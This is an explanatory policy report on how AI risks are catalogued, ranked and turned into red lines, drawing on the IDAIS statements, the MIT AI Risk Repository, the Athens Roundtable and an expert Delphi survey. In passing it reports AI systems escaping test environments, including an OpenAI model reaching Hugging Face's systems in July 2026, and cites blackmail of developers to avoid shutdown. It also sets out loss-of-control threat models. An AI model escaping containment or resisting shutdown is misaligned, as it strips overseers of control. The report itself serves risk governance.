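# Frameworks for combining diverse AI risks, and their use in choosing responses and revising red lines

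## What are AI risk frameworks and red lines?

A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) has to deal with harms that have little in common. Criminals use synthetic voices to defraud people, and software that screens job applicants can reject some of them because of their sex or ethnicity. The regulator may also have to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks, terrorists using a chatbot to help make a weapon, and a loss of human control over a highly capable system. Investigators can count fraud victims, but they have no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control to study. One budget must cover all of these risks, and time that an inspector spends auditing hiring software can't be spent testing what information a chatbot provides about pathogens.

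An AI risk framework is an explicit method for listing the harms AI could cause, comparing them and choosing what to do about each. For harms that seem too grave to manage case by case, scientists, campaigners and officials have proposed red lines, which are limits on AI that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Some limits of this kind already exist. The European Union bans certain uses of AI outright, and several developers have written stopping points into their safety frameworks, but there is no internationally agreed set.

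### Hazard, risk and expected harm

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon. A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood over a stated period and its severity, measured in deaths, money or lost rights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A model's skill at finding flaws in software causes harm only when an attacker uses it against a target whose defences fail, so a higher score on a hacking test does not necessarily mean more damage.

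Expected harm combines likelihood and severity in one number, the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its size. As an invented example, suppose AI-assisted fraud will cost a country either $100 million (90% probability) or $300 million (10%) next year. Its expected harm is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = $120 million. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 1% probability and would cost $10 billion, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = $100 million, slightly less than that of fraud. But if an expert puts the probability of the grid attack at 2%, its expected harm doubles to $200 million and the order reverses, and few people could use data to justify choosing 1% over 2%. Expected harm also doesn't show that a grid attack would cost more than thirty times as much as a bad year of fraud.

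### Collecting, ranking and adding up

"Aggregation" of risks can mean any of three operations, and each serves a different decision.

Collecting means putting risks in one list, usually sorted by a taxonomy, which is a stated set of categories. A list helps an office decide whether it has overlooked a risk and which agency should be responsible for each one. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue, has many overlapping entries, but this matters little to a reader who is checking for gaps.

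Ranking means putting risks in order. It helps decide priorities, such as where to send the next inspector or research grant. It does not require a common unit, so a panel can place cyberattacks above discrimination without settling how much worse they are. Because a ranking does not measure the size of each risk, it cannot show whether the top risk is tolerable or whether the bottom one is small enough to leave alone.

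An office needs to add up risks when it has to decide whether a system's overall risk is acceptable, or whether a safeguard that costs $50 million prevents more than $50 million in harm. In the example above, fraud and the grid attack have a combined expected harm of $220 million. The sum is sound only if both figures use the same unit and don't overlap. A theft of bank passwords listed under both fraud and cyberattack would be counted twice. Discrimination cannot be included until somebody assigns a price, or some other common measure, to an unfair refusal.

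### Red lines and thresholds

A clear example of a red line is the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it in November 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The principle doesn't depend on a stated probability of error, and it makes no exception for a machine that could decide faster or more accurately than a human.

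A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of harm. For example, a regulator might refuse any system with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people (again an invented figure). According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That definition specifies severity, but a complete threshold would also include a maximum probability.

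A capability threshold is a limit on what an AI system can do, used in place of a limit on risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 agreed on one in outline. They said severe risks could arise if a model could give non-state actors meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Capability thresholds are practical because testers can examine a model in a laboratory, whereas the probability of an attack also depends on the attackers, their suppliers and the police. However, Jackson and colleagues find the term "meaningful uplift" too vague to enforce consistently, though they accept that it addresses the right concern.

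Thresholds and red lines also differ in what happens when a system reaches them. A developer whose model passes a threshold usually has to add safeguards and may then proceed, while a red line rules out proceeding even with added safeguards. The same boundary can thus be a threshold under one rule and a red line under another, so it helps to check what the rule requires before relying on the label.

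### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Red lines also differ in what they restrict. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, separates prohibited uses from prohibited behaviours. In its examples, a red line on use forbids a person to direct a system to impersonate someone, even if the system is able to, while a red line on behaviour requires the system to be designed so that it never claims to be human, even when a user orders it to. A third kind of red line, on capability, would forbid building a system that is able to do the prohibited thing at all.

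Whether a red line bans a use, a behaviour or a capability determines who must prove what. Police and regulators enforce a ban on uses by investigating people, mostly after the event. A ban on behaviour requires the developer to show in advance that the system will refuse under practically any instruction, including "jailbreak" prompts designed to get round its safeguards. A ban on capability requires testers to look for the most a system can do. It also rules out legitimate uses of that capability. For example, a model that can imitate any voice can also restore speech to a patient who has lost it.

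All of them are hard to make precise. The article proposes fixing two boundaries, one where conduct is clearly acceptable and one where it clearly is not, and narrowing the grey area between them case by case. An AI system copying itself without permission is an identifiable act, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that asks for more computing time to finish a harmless job is also acquiring resources. The article concedes that developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a behavioural line. It argues that they must then redesign the systems, just as a nuclear operator must prove a very low failure rate before starting a reactor. The argument is consistent, but a strictly applied behavioural red line could keep most current models off the market, even for harmless uses, and the article does not estimate how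 much would be lost.

### From Beijing to the Global Call

The demand for AI red lines took its present form in three steps between March 2024 and September 2025. On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The research organisation FAR.AI hosted the meeting through its Safe AI Forum, together with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials.

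IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
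- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

The ban on deception supports the other four red lines, because testing a system against them is of little use if it can fool the tester. Most of the lines restrict what a system is able to do or help others do, though the one on power-seeking restricts its actual behavior. None of them contains a number, and they use the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" where a risk threshold would give a probability or a sum of money. The scientists called the list non-exhaustive, promised to build on it, and placed the burden of proof on developers. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later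 meeting in Venice, they asked that developers demonstrate compliance to their national authorities.

Two months after Beijing, governments and companies took up the issue. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) list 16 companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, that made voluntary promises about their most advanced models. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it had chosen them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. The companies could largely choose their own thresholds, basing them on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

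The next day, 27 nations and the European Union pledged to develop shared thresholds. China attended the summit, but the UK government did not list it among the signatories.

The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, The Future Society and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), it had more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the text itself, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the signatories ask governments to agree on red lines by the end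 of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

On the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* in its French version, the organisers say that they endorse no specific prohibition and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Their examples of uses that could be banned include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and social scoring. Their examples of behaviours, a category that also covers capabilities, include unauthorised self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. The vagueness probably helped to gather signatures from people who would disagree over particular clauses, but it left the hardest part, defining the lines, undone.

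The organisers report some convergence since then. They write that the same six subjects came up independently in six workshops across five countries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is modest evidence, because the campaign convened the workshops itself, and people who agree that a subject belongs on the list may still disagree about where to draw the line.

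### The demand in late 2026

Days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Pressure for limits had nonetheless grown a year later. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines before the Human Rights Council. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). His examples are behaviours but his conclusion is about capability, a mismatch that anyone drafting actual rules would have to correct.

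Türk said that the states that host AI or belong to its supply chains should at least agree on common red lines, and he also wanted independent verification, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН*, a Bulgarian report based on agency dispatches. A week later he wrote to states and companies that self-regulation was an urgent first step but not enough, and that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept, according to Insider.gr's *ΟΗΕ*, which summarizes the letter in Greek.

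More specific proposals appeared the same month. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed human control over AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that Washington and Beijing could not use the same phrase for different degrees of machine autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times reported them. On 24 September two of the Global Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, published *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect. It urges governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems.

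UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for both a general framework for managing AI risks and a few absolute prohibitions. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The next day he told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone, and repeated his call for a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

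Its timetable runs almost a year past the Global Call's deadline. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the Bridgetown summit sought common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules. The industry remains split as well. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

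Governments that take up these demands have to repeatedly collect and compare risks, choose a response to each, set limits where only prohibition will do, observe what happens, and revise. A single event can affect every step. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, a regulator could add escape from testing to its list of risks, raise its estimate of the risk from autonomous cyberattacks, and reassign inspectors accordingly. It would also have to ask whether the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which is limited to attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", covers such a break-in, and whether it should.

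## Why use a structured framework instead of an ad hoc list?

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 produced five red lines in two days. A structured framework takes far longer because its makers first have to decide where to look for risks, which categories to use, how to assign each risk to one, and how to change the result later.

Five claims support the extra work of using a structured framework instead of an ad hoc list. A framework may overlook fewer risks. It may let offices compare their findings, because they all use the same name for the same risk. Outsiders can inspect its assumptions. It may keep one dramatic news event from drawing attention away from other risks, and its users can correct it because they can find the step that went wrong. A framework can do well on one of these points and badly on another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

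### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks taken from existing lists, is a good test case because its makers published each step they took to build it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that they began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language work that mentioned AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Adding work found through reference lists, later citations and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records.

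Two reviewers read titles and abstracts in an order set by software, which learned from their decisions and moved likely candidates to the top. They stopped when relevant papers no longer turned up, which left 9,343 records unread. They nearly missed an important paper, one of four they already knew to be relevant, because it was several thousand places down the queue. They found it only after switching to a different ranking model.

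Of the 43 documents the team kept, only 21 came from the database search. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts, so even a systematic review depended on people who happened to know the field. Experts and members of the public have since recommended another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31 of them.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) listed 777 risks from 43 documents in its first edition, and the 2026 edition lists 1,725 from 74. Many entries overlap, and some documents divide the subject much more finely than others, so the number of known dangers did not double along with the number of entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 brought about 600 new entries, while nine added that December brought about 200.

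The team classified the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers take an existing taxonomy, try to place every item in it, change the categories where items don't fit, and repeat until the categories stop changing. The team did this twice because some documents sorted risks by cause and others by resulting harm.

The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. For example, when a person uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the harm is caused by a human, intentional, and after deployment. Each category also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

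The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many entries did not fit, especially those about failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition between developers. After revision the taxonomy had seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
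- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

### Does a framework overlook fewer risks?

The average source document in the current edition covers eight of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covers one and the broadest 20. Coverage was similar in the first edition. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that the average document then covered 34% of 23 subdomains, and that nearly a quarter of the documents covered less than 20%. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the first edition's documents. But only two of the 74 documents in the current edition discuss the welfare and rights of AI systems, and 7% discuss risks from interactions between AI systems.

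An office that used one of these documents as its checklist would therefore probably miss about two-thirds of the categories. This is a strong reason to pool many lists when checking for gaps.

Low coverage does not mean the documents are faulty. A paper on catastrophic risks need not discuss biased hiring software, and a paper on language models can reasonably leave out robots. Low coverage is also partly a product of the method. Suppose one paper lists fraud and bias, another bias and weapons, and a third weapons and job losses. Pooling them gives four categories, so each paper covers only half, even though none contains a mistake. If the MIT team had merged its 24 subdomains into ten, average coverage would have risen with no change to the papers.

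Pooling sources also has limits, since it cannot reveal a risk that no source describes and may make one that few describe easy to overlook. Only 13% of the repository's entries concern harms that arise before deployment, and roughly 6% at most concern harms that an AI system causes before deployment. The OpenAI model's escape to Hugging Face in July 2026 belongs in the smaller group. An office that consulted the repository beforehand could have found warnings about this kind of event, but not if it read only the categories with the most entries.

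### Comparison with a list made by discussion

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London to discuss which AI risks should never be permitted. They included staff of governments, AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. The session was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts the results into seven domains and states that the specific red lines are ideas that gathered "notable support" but do not represent full consensus.

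The table sets these domains beside the MIT subdomains that come closest, judging by the descriptions in the two documents. The matches are approximate.

| Athens domain | Red lines that participants discussed | Closest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | No encouragement of self-harm; no release of systems with "superhuman persuasion"; no ability to generate child sexual abuse material | Toxic content; influence at scale; fraud and targeted manipulation; overreliance |
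| Loss of control | No autonomous self-modification; no access to a model's own hosting infrastructure or to large financial services; no covert coordination | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; multi-agent risks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | No help with developing such weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | No hidden communication between models; strict limits on access to sensitive data | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; privacy; multi-agent risks |
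| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | No control of power, water or finance without human intervention | Loss of human agency; lack of robustness; security of AI systems |
| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | No attacks on people without meaningful human control; no autonomous nuclear launch | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; loss of human agency |
| Human rights and justice | No criminal sanctions decided by AI; a right to contest decisions; no political surveillance | Surveillance and influence at scale; lack of transparency; loss of human agency |

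The Athens list has no category for unfair discrimination, job losses, environmental damage, ordinary factual errors or the welfare of AI systems. Most of these gaps arise because the organisers asked for risks that nobody should permit. Few people would ban data centres for using electricity, for example. Its lack of a category for discrimination is harder to explain, because many countries already forbid discrimination outright and the documents in the MIT collection mention it often.

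The MIT taxonomy also lacks separate categories for children, critical infrastructure and courts. One subdomain includes malware, nerve agents, engineered viruses and autonomous drones, covering most of three Athens domains, while socioeconomic and environmental harm is divided into six subdomains. This imbalance probably comes from the taxonomy's template, which Weidinger and colleagues designed for language models and which put all malicious uses under one heading.

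The lopsided division affects the coverage figures, because a document that discusses only malware counts as covering the whole subdomain, even if it never mentions biological weapons. Anyone ranking the 24 subdomains would also have to rank malware and engineered viruses equally. The Athens categories are more useful for drafting red lines, because a ban on helping to make nerve agents needs different wording, testers and treaties from a ban on autonomous drones.

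### Can different offices compare their results?

People who write about AI risks often use one word for different problems. As Slattery and colleagues point out, a "privacy" risk can be a model leaking personal details from its training data or a government surveilling people. Two agencies could both name privacy as their main concern but need different remedies. Shared categories would make the difference clear. The MIT taxonomy, for example, puts leaks under privacy and security, and malicious surveillance under misuse.

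This works only if different people put the same risk in the same category, which the team has not tested with outsiders. One team member classified each entry, consulting colleagues about some. Many placements are debatable. For example, disinformation written by AI fits under both misinformation and misuse, but the coders had to choose one. In the causal taxonomy, they classified the cause of the harm as "other" for 20% of entries and the intent as "other" for 30%. One reason is that people and AI systems cause many harms together, so neither "human" nor "AI" fits.

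A more serious error is to read the percentages as shares of harm, when they are shares of entries in documents. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address the 37% of risks that come from human decisions, and technical standards for the 42% that come from AI systems. In the 2024 edition, the figures were 34% for humans and 51% for AI systems, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The difference reflects a change in the collection, to which the team had added 31 documents, and is not evidence that AI systems had become a smaller part of the danger. A regulator who used either set of figures to divide a budget would be funding risks according to how much had been written about them.

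### Can outsiders inspect the assumptions?

The repository does best at letting readers check its choices. The team reports that it excluded non-English documents because it lacked the resources to translate them, added two grounds for exclusion after registering its plan, and chose Yampolskiy's scheme partly because other researchers cite it often. Any of these choices could distort the result, and critics who think one did can download the data, change the rule and see whether the result changes.

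Readers of the Athens report can do much less. The Future Society invited selected groups of experts and applied the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Its staff then used deliberation software to help analyse anonymised transcripts. The report does not give the number of participants who supported each red line, so readers cannot tell an idea with 60 supporters from one with 20. The Future Society also co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which probably influenced who came and how the organisers framed the questions. The secrecy did allow officials and company employees to say things they could not have said in public.

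### Does a framework resist the news and allow correction?

After a spectacular hacking incident, people asked to name the most important AI risks will probably think of hacking. An office that works through all 24 subdomains of the taxonomy every year has to write at least something about environmental harm, even in a year of cyberattacks. The taxonomy also includes AI welfare, which people could easily overlook in a discussion.

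A framework gives only limited protection against chasing headlines, because the documents behind it also reflect fashions. Of these documents, 93% were published after 2020, and where they specify a type of AI, it is most often a large language model. Slattery and colleagues note that few frameworks deal with AI agents, which act with little supervision, or with several systems interacting. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is, so an office can fill in every line and still spend its whole budget on the latest scandal. A later study, in which 272 experts ranked the risks, supplies some of the missing information. The team studied documents rather than the decisions of offices that use the repository, so the idea that a framework makes officials less responsive to headlines is a plausible guess.

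There is better evidence that a framework can be corrected. The MIT team reviews suggestions twice a year and logs each new version, and the number of subdomains has risen from 23 to 24. Keeping it current takes steady work, and the MIT AI Risk Repository home page still lists 65 source documents instead of 74. The team has promised to label the database as an archive if updates stop.

People can also revise an ad hoc list, and the Athens participants expected to refine their red lines continually, partly in response to real incidents. But errors in such a list are hard to recognise because there is no rule it must satisfy. For example, in the domain of cyber-offensive capabilities, the participants named AI systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. The two red lines in that domain cover hidden communication between models and access to sensitive data, but neither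 forbids the attacks. A rule that every unacceptable risk must have at least one red line would have exposed this gap before publication.

### Do formulas judge better than people?

Besides collecting and sorting risks, someone has to combine many facts into a judgement, such as which company to inspect. Psychologists have studied this step for decades. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, compares two ways of doing it. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule or equation turns the same facts into a prediction. Across the 136 studies reviewed, the mechanical method almost always predicted at least as well as the clinical one.

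*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, which are made by formula, were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals' judgments. They were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even so, the result counts against the common belief that an experienced professional will usually predict better than a simple rule.

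Some AI risks resemble the cases in these studies. Suppose a labour inspectorate gives hiring software points for the number of applicants it screens, the gap in rejection rates between ethnic groups, and the lack of any way to appeal, then inspects the products with the most points. After a year it can check whether high scorers broke the law more often than low scorers, and change the points accordingly. A formula would probably work well here because the inspectorate has many cases, clear outcomes and quick feedback.

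There are no past cases of an AI-assisted pandemic or a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate the weights, so experts have to supply them by judgement, and the formula then contains the opinions it was supposed to replace. If the predicted disaster does not happen, that provides little evidence about whether the weights were right, because a 1% risk usually doesn't materialise. AI systems also change quickly, so a rule that worked for one generation of models may fail for the next.

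A fixed rule still has some value for rare harms because it treats the same facts the same way every time. It also prevents a panel from quietly giving more weight to biological weapons than to cyberattacks because one member is a persuasive biologist. But consistent estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. The evidence from Grove and colleagues also applies only to methods that combine information by a rule. The MIT repository has no such rule, so their evidence does not directly support the claim that using the repository leads to better decisions.

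### Sorting risks by their structure

Grouping risks by topic helps an office decide which experts to consult, but it is little help in deciding what to do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions and links possible measures to those descriptions. The table applies this scheme to gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI until they can no longer direct it.

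| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Gradual loss of control | Measures that Chin attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Unintentional | Better accountability; analysis of what caused past incidents |
| Competency | A model that succeeds at something harmful, or one that fails at its task | Variable | Capability tests for the first; work on trustworthiness for the second |
| Entity | Humans, AI systems or both | Variable | Depends on who acts; for AI agents, ways to monitor them |
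| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Multi-agent | Maps of how agents interact; shared infrastructure for agents |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events, or feedback loops and cascades | Non-linear | Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions between working parts |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to third parties | Internalised (those involved) | No special measure |
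| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of another effect | Variable | For indirect effects, evaluation in real-world use |

Chin also traces a path from hazard to harm. Companies adopt capable AI systems because they are useful, the systems displace workers, and people who can't earn a living lose control over their own lives. The hazard here is general capability, which nearly everyone wants, so an office can do little at the start of the path. Most of the useful measures come later, in managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

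Chin gives the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical parallel. One large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs, and almost $1 trillion of value briefly disappeared from the US stock market. The crash took minutes, but a years-long shift to automated trading had made it possible.

The dimensions separate risks that share a name. Chin treats sudden loss of control as caused by a single superintelligent system through a direct chain of events, so the main remedy is to halt development in time. That would do little against gradual loss of control, which no single system causes. The dimensions also group risks from different fields. In Chin's scheme, CBRN and cyber risks differ only in whether a human must carry out the attack. In either case, developers can verify their customers' identities, watch for malicious use and test what their models can do, so one programme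 could cover both.

The scheme is no more objective than a taxonomy by topic. Chin's detailed account of gradual loss of control lists competency and order as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Chin also classifies CBRN attacks as internalised. This is odd, because Chin defines internalised harm as falling mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and the victims of a biological attack are bystanders. The label matters in practice because Chin recommends impact assessments for risks that spill over onto third parties. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, that each pathway describes only one scenario, and that the method assigns no probabilities or severities. But because Chin published an answer for every dimension, readers can find and dispute these classifications.

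### When a list is the better choice

The most obvious advantage of an ad hoc list is speed. The Athens participants covered seven domains in several hours, and a government that must respond to an incident within a week cannot wait for a systematic review.

People can also agree on a list when they disagree about the reasons for it. One delegate may oppose autonomous nuclear launch because software makes mistakes, another because a rapid exchange between machines could start a war by accident, and a third because only a human should decide to kill. All three can sign the same sentence prohibiting it. If they first had to classify the risk by cause or estimate its probability, they might never agree on that sentence. Several Athens participants took a similar approach to CBRN weapons, preferring to apply the existing weapons treaties to AI because negotiating a new treaty could produce a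 weaker text.

Finally, a list doesn't give a false impression of precision. A figure such as 42% looks like a measurement even when it only counts entries in a database, but "participants raised seven domains" does not. The drawback of a list is that people may agree on the words while disagreeing about what they mean. The Athens participants found it difficult to define "material" manipulation, or to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm.

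A list is therefore better for opening a negotiation, responding to an emergency, and agreeing on a few prohibitions that people support for different reasons. A framework is worth the effort when an office has to divide a budget among many risks every year, when several agencies need to combine their findings, or when a court or parliament may ask why the office ignored something.

A group can often use both a framework and an ad hoc list. Participants could first write down their own concerns, so that the framework's categories don't shape their thinking, and then go through the 24 MIT subdomains and give a reason for each one they left out. In London this might have taken another hour. The participants would have had to say whether they left out discrimination because it was not grave enough for a red line, because existing laws already dealt with it, or because nobody had brought it up.

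## How have experts ranked AI risks against one another?

The 24 categories of the MIT taxonomy are not ranked by importance, so an office that uses them as a checklist still has to decide where to start. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists how much harm each of the 24 risks was likely to cause by 2030. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole, and few had compared individual risks.

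### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. Participants give ratings and reasons, see how the others answered, and may then revise their answers. The answers are anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague openly. The three rounds were held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers sent out the experts' written comments, histograms of the ratings, and AI-generated summaries.

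The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, each needed at least two years in a relevant post or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. About 45% worked at universities, 12 worked for governments, and only nine for frontier AI companies (developers of the most advanced models). Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the analysis.

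The recruitment method probably raised the estimates. Some experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A panel of risk specialists leaves most of these people out. The difference in concern doesn't show which group is right, since studying the subject may correct complacency, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

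### How an expert spreads 100 points

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, privacy and democratic norms. These are the definitions for physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
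| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The points are probabilities, so an expert who puts 15 points on "severe" believes there is a 15% chance that the risk will cause severe harm within five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. Whether deaths, money and lost rights belong on one scale is a separate problem.

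To get a single score, the researchers multiply each level's number by its probability and add the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an expert who puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. The products, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to 2.55.

This average can hide large differences of opinion. One panel member, rating discrimination, put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, which gives a score of 3.3 with no chance of catastrophe. A hypothetical colleague who spread the points 15, 15, 20, 25 and 25 over the five levels would also give a score of 3.3, but with a 25% chance of catastrophe. Reports should therefore give the probability of catastrophe alongside the mean.

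Experts filled in the scale for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their present practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

### What the experts expected

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the number of experts who claimed expertise in each risk.

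| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9–26.4] | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0–21.6] | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1–27.5] | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1–24.8] | 11% | 80 |
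| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9–18.1] | Between 5% and 10% | 71 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive, hack, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, a malfunction or the system's own aims. The two categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could belong to either. An office that funded separate programmes for each category might pay twice to prevent the same attack.

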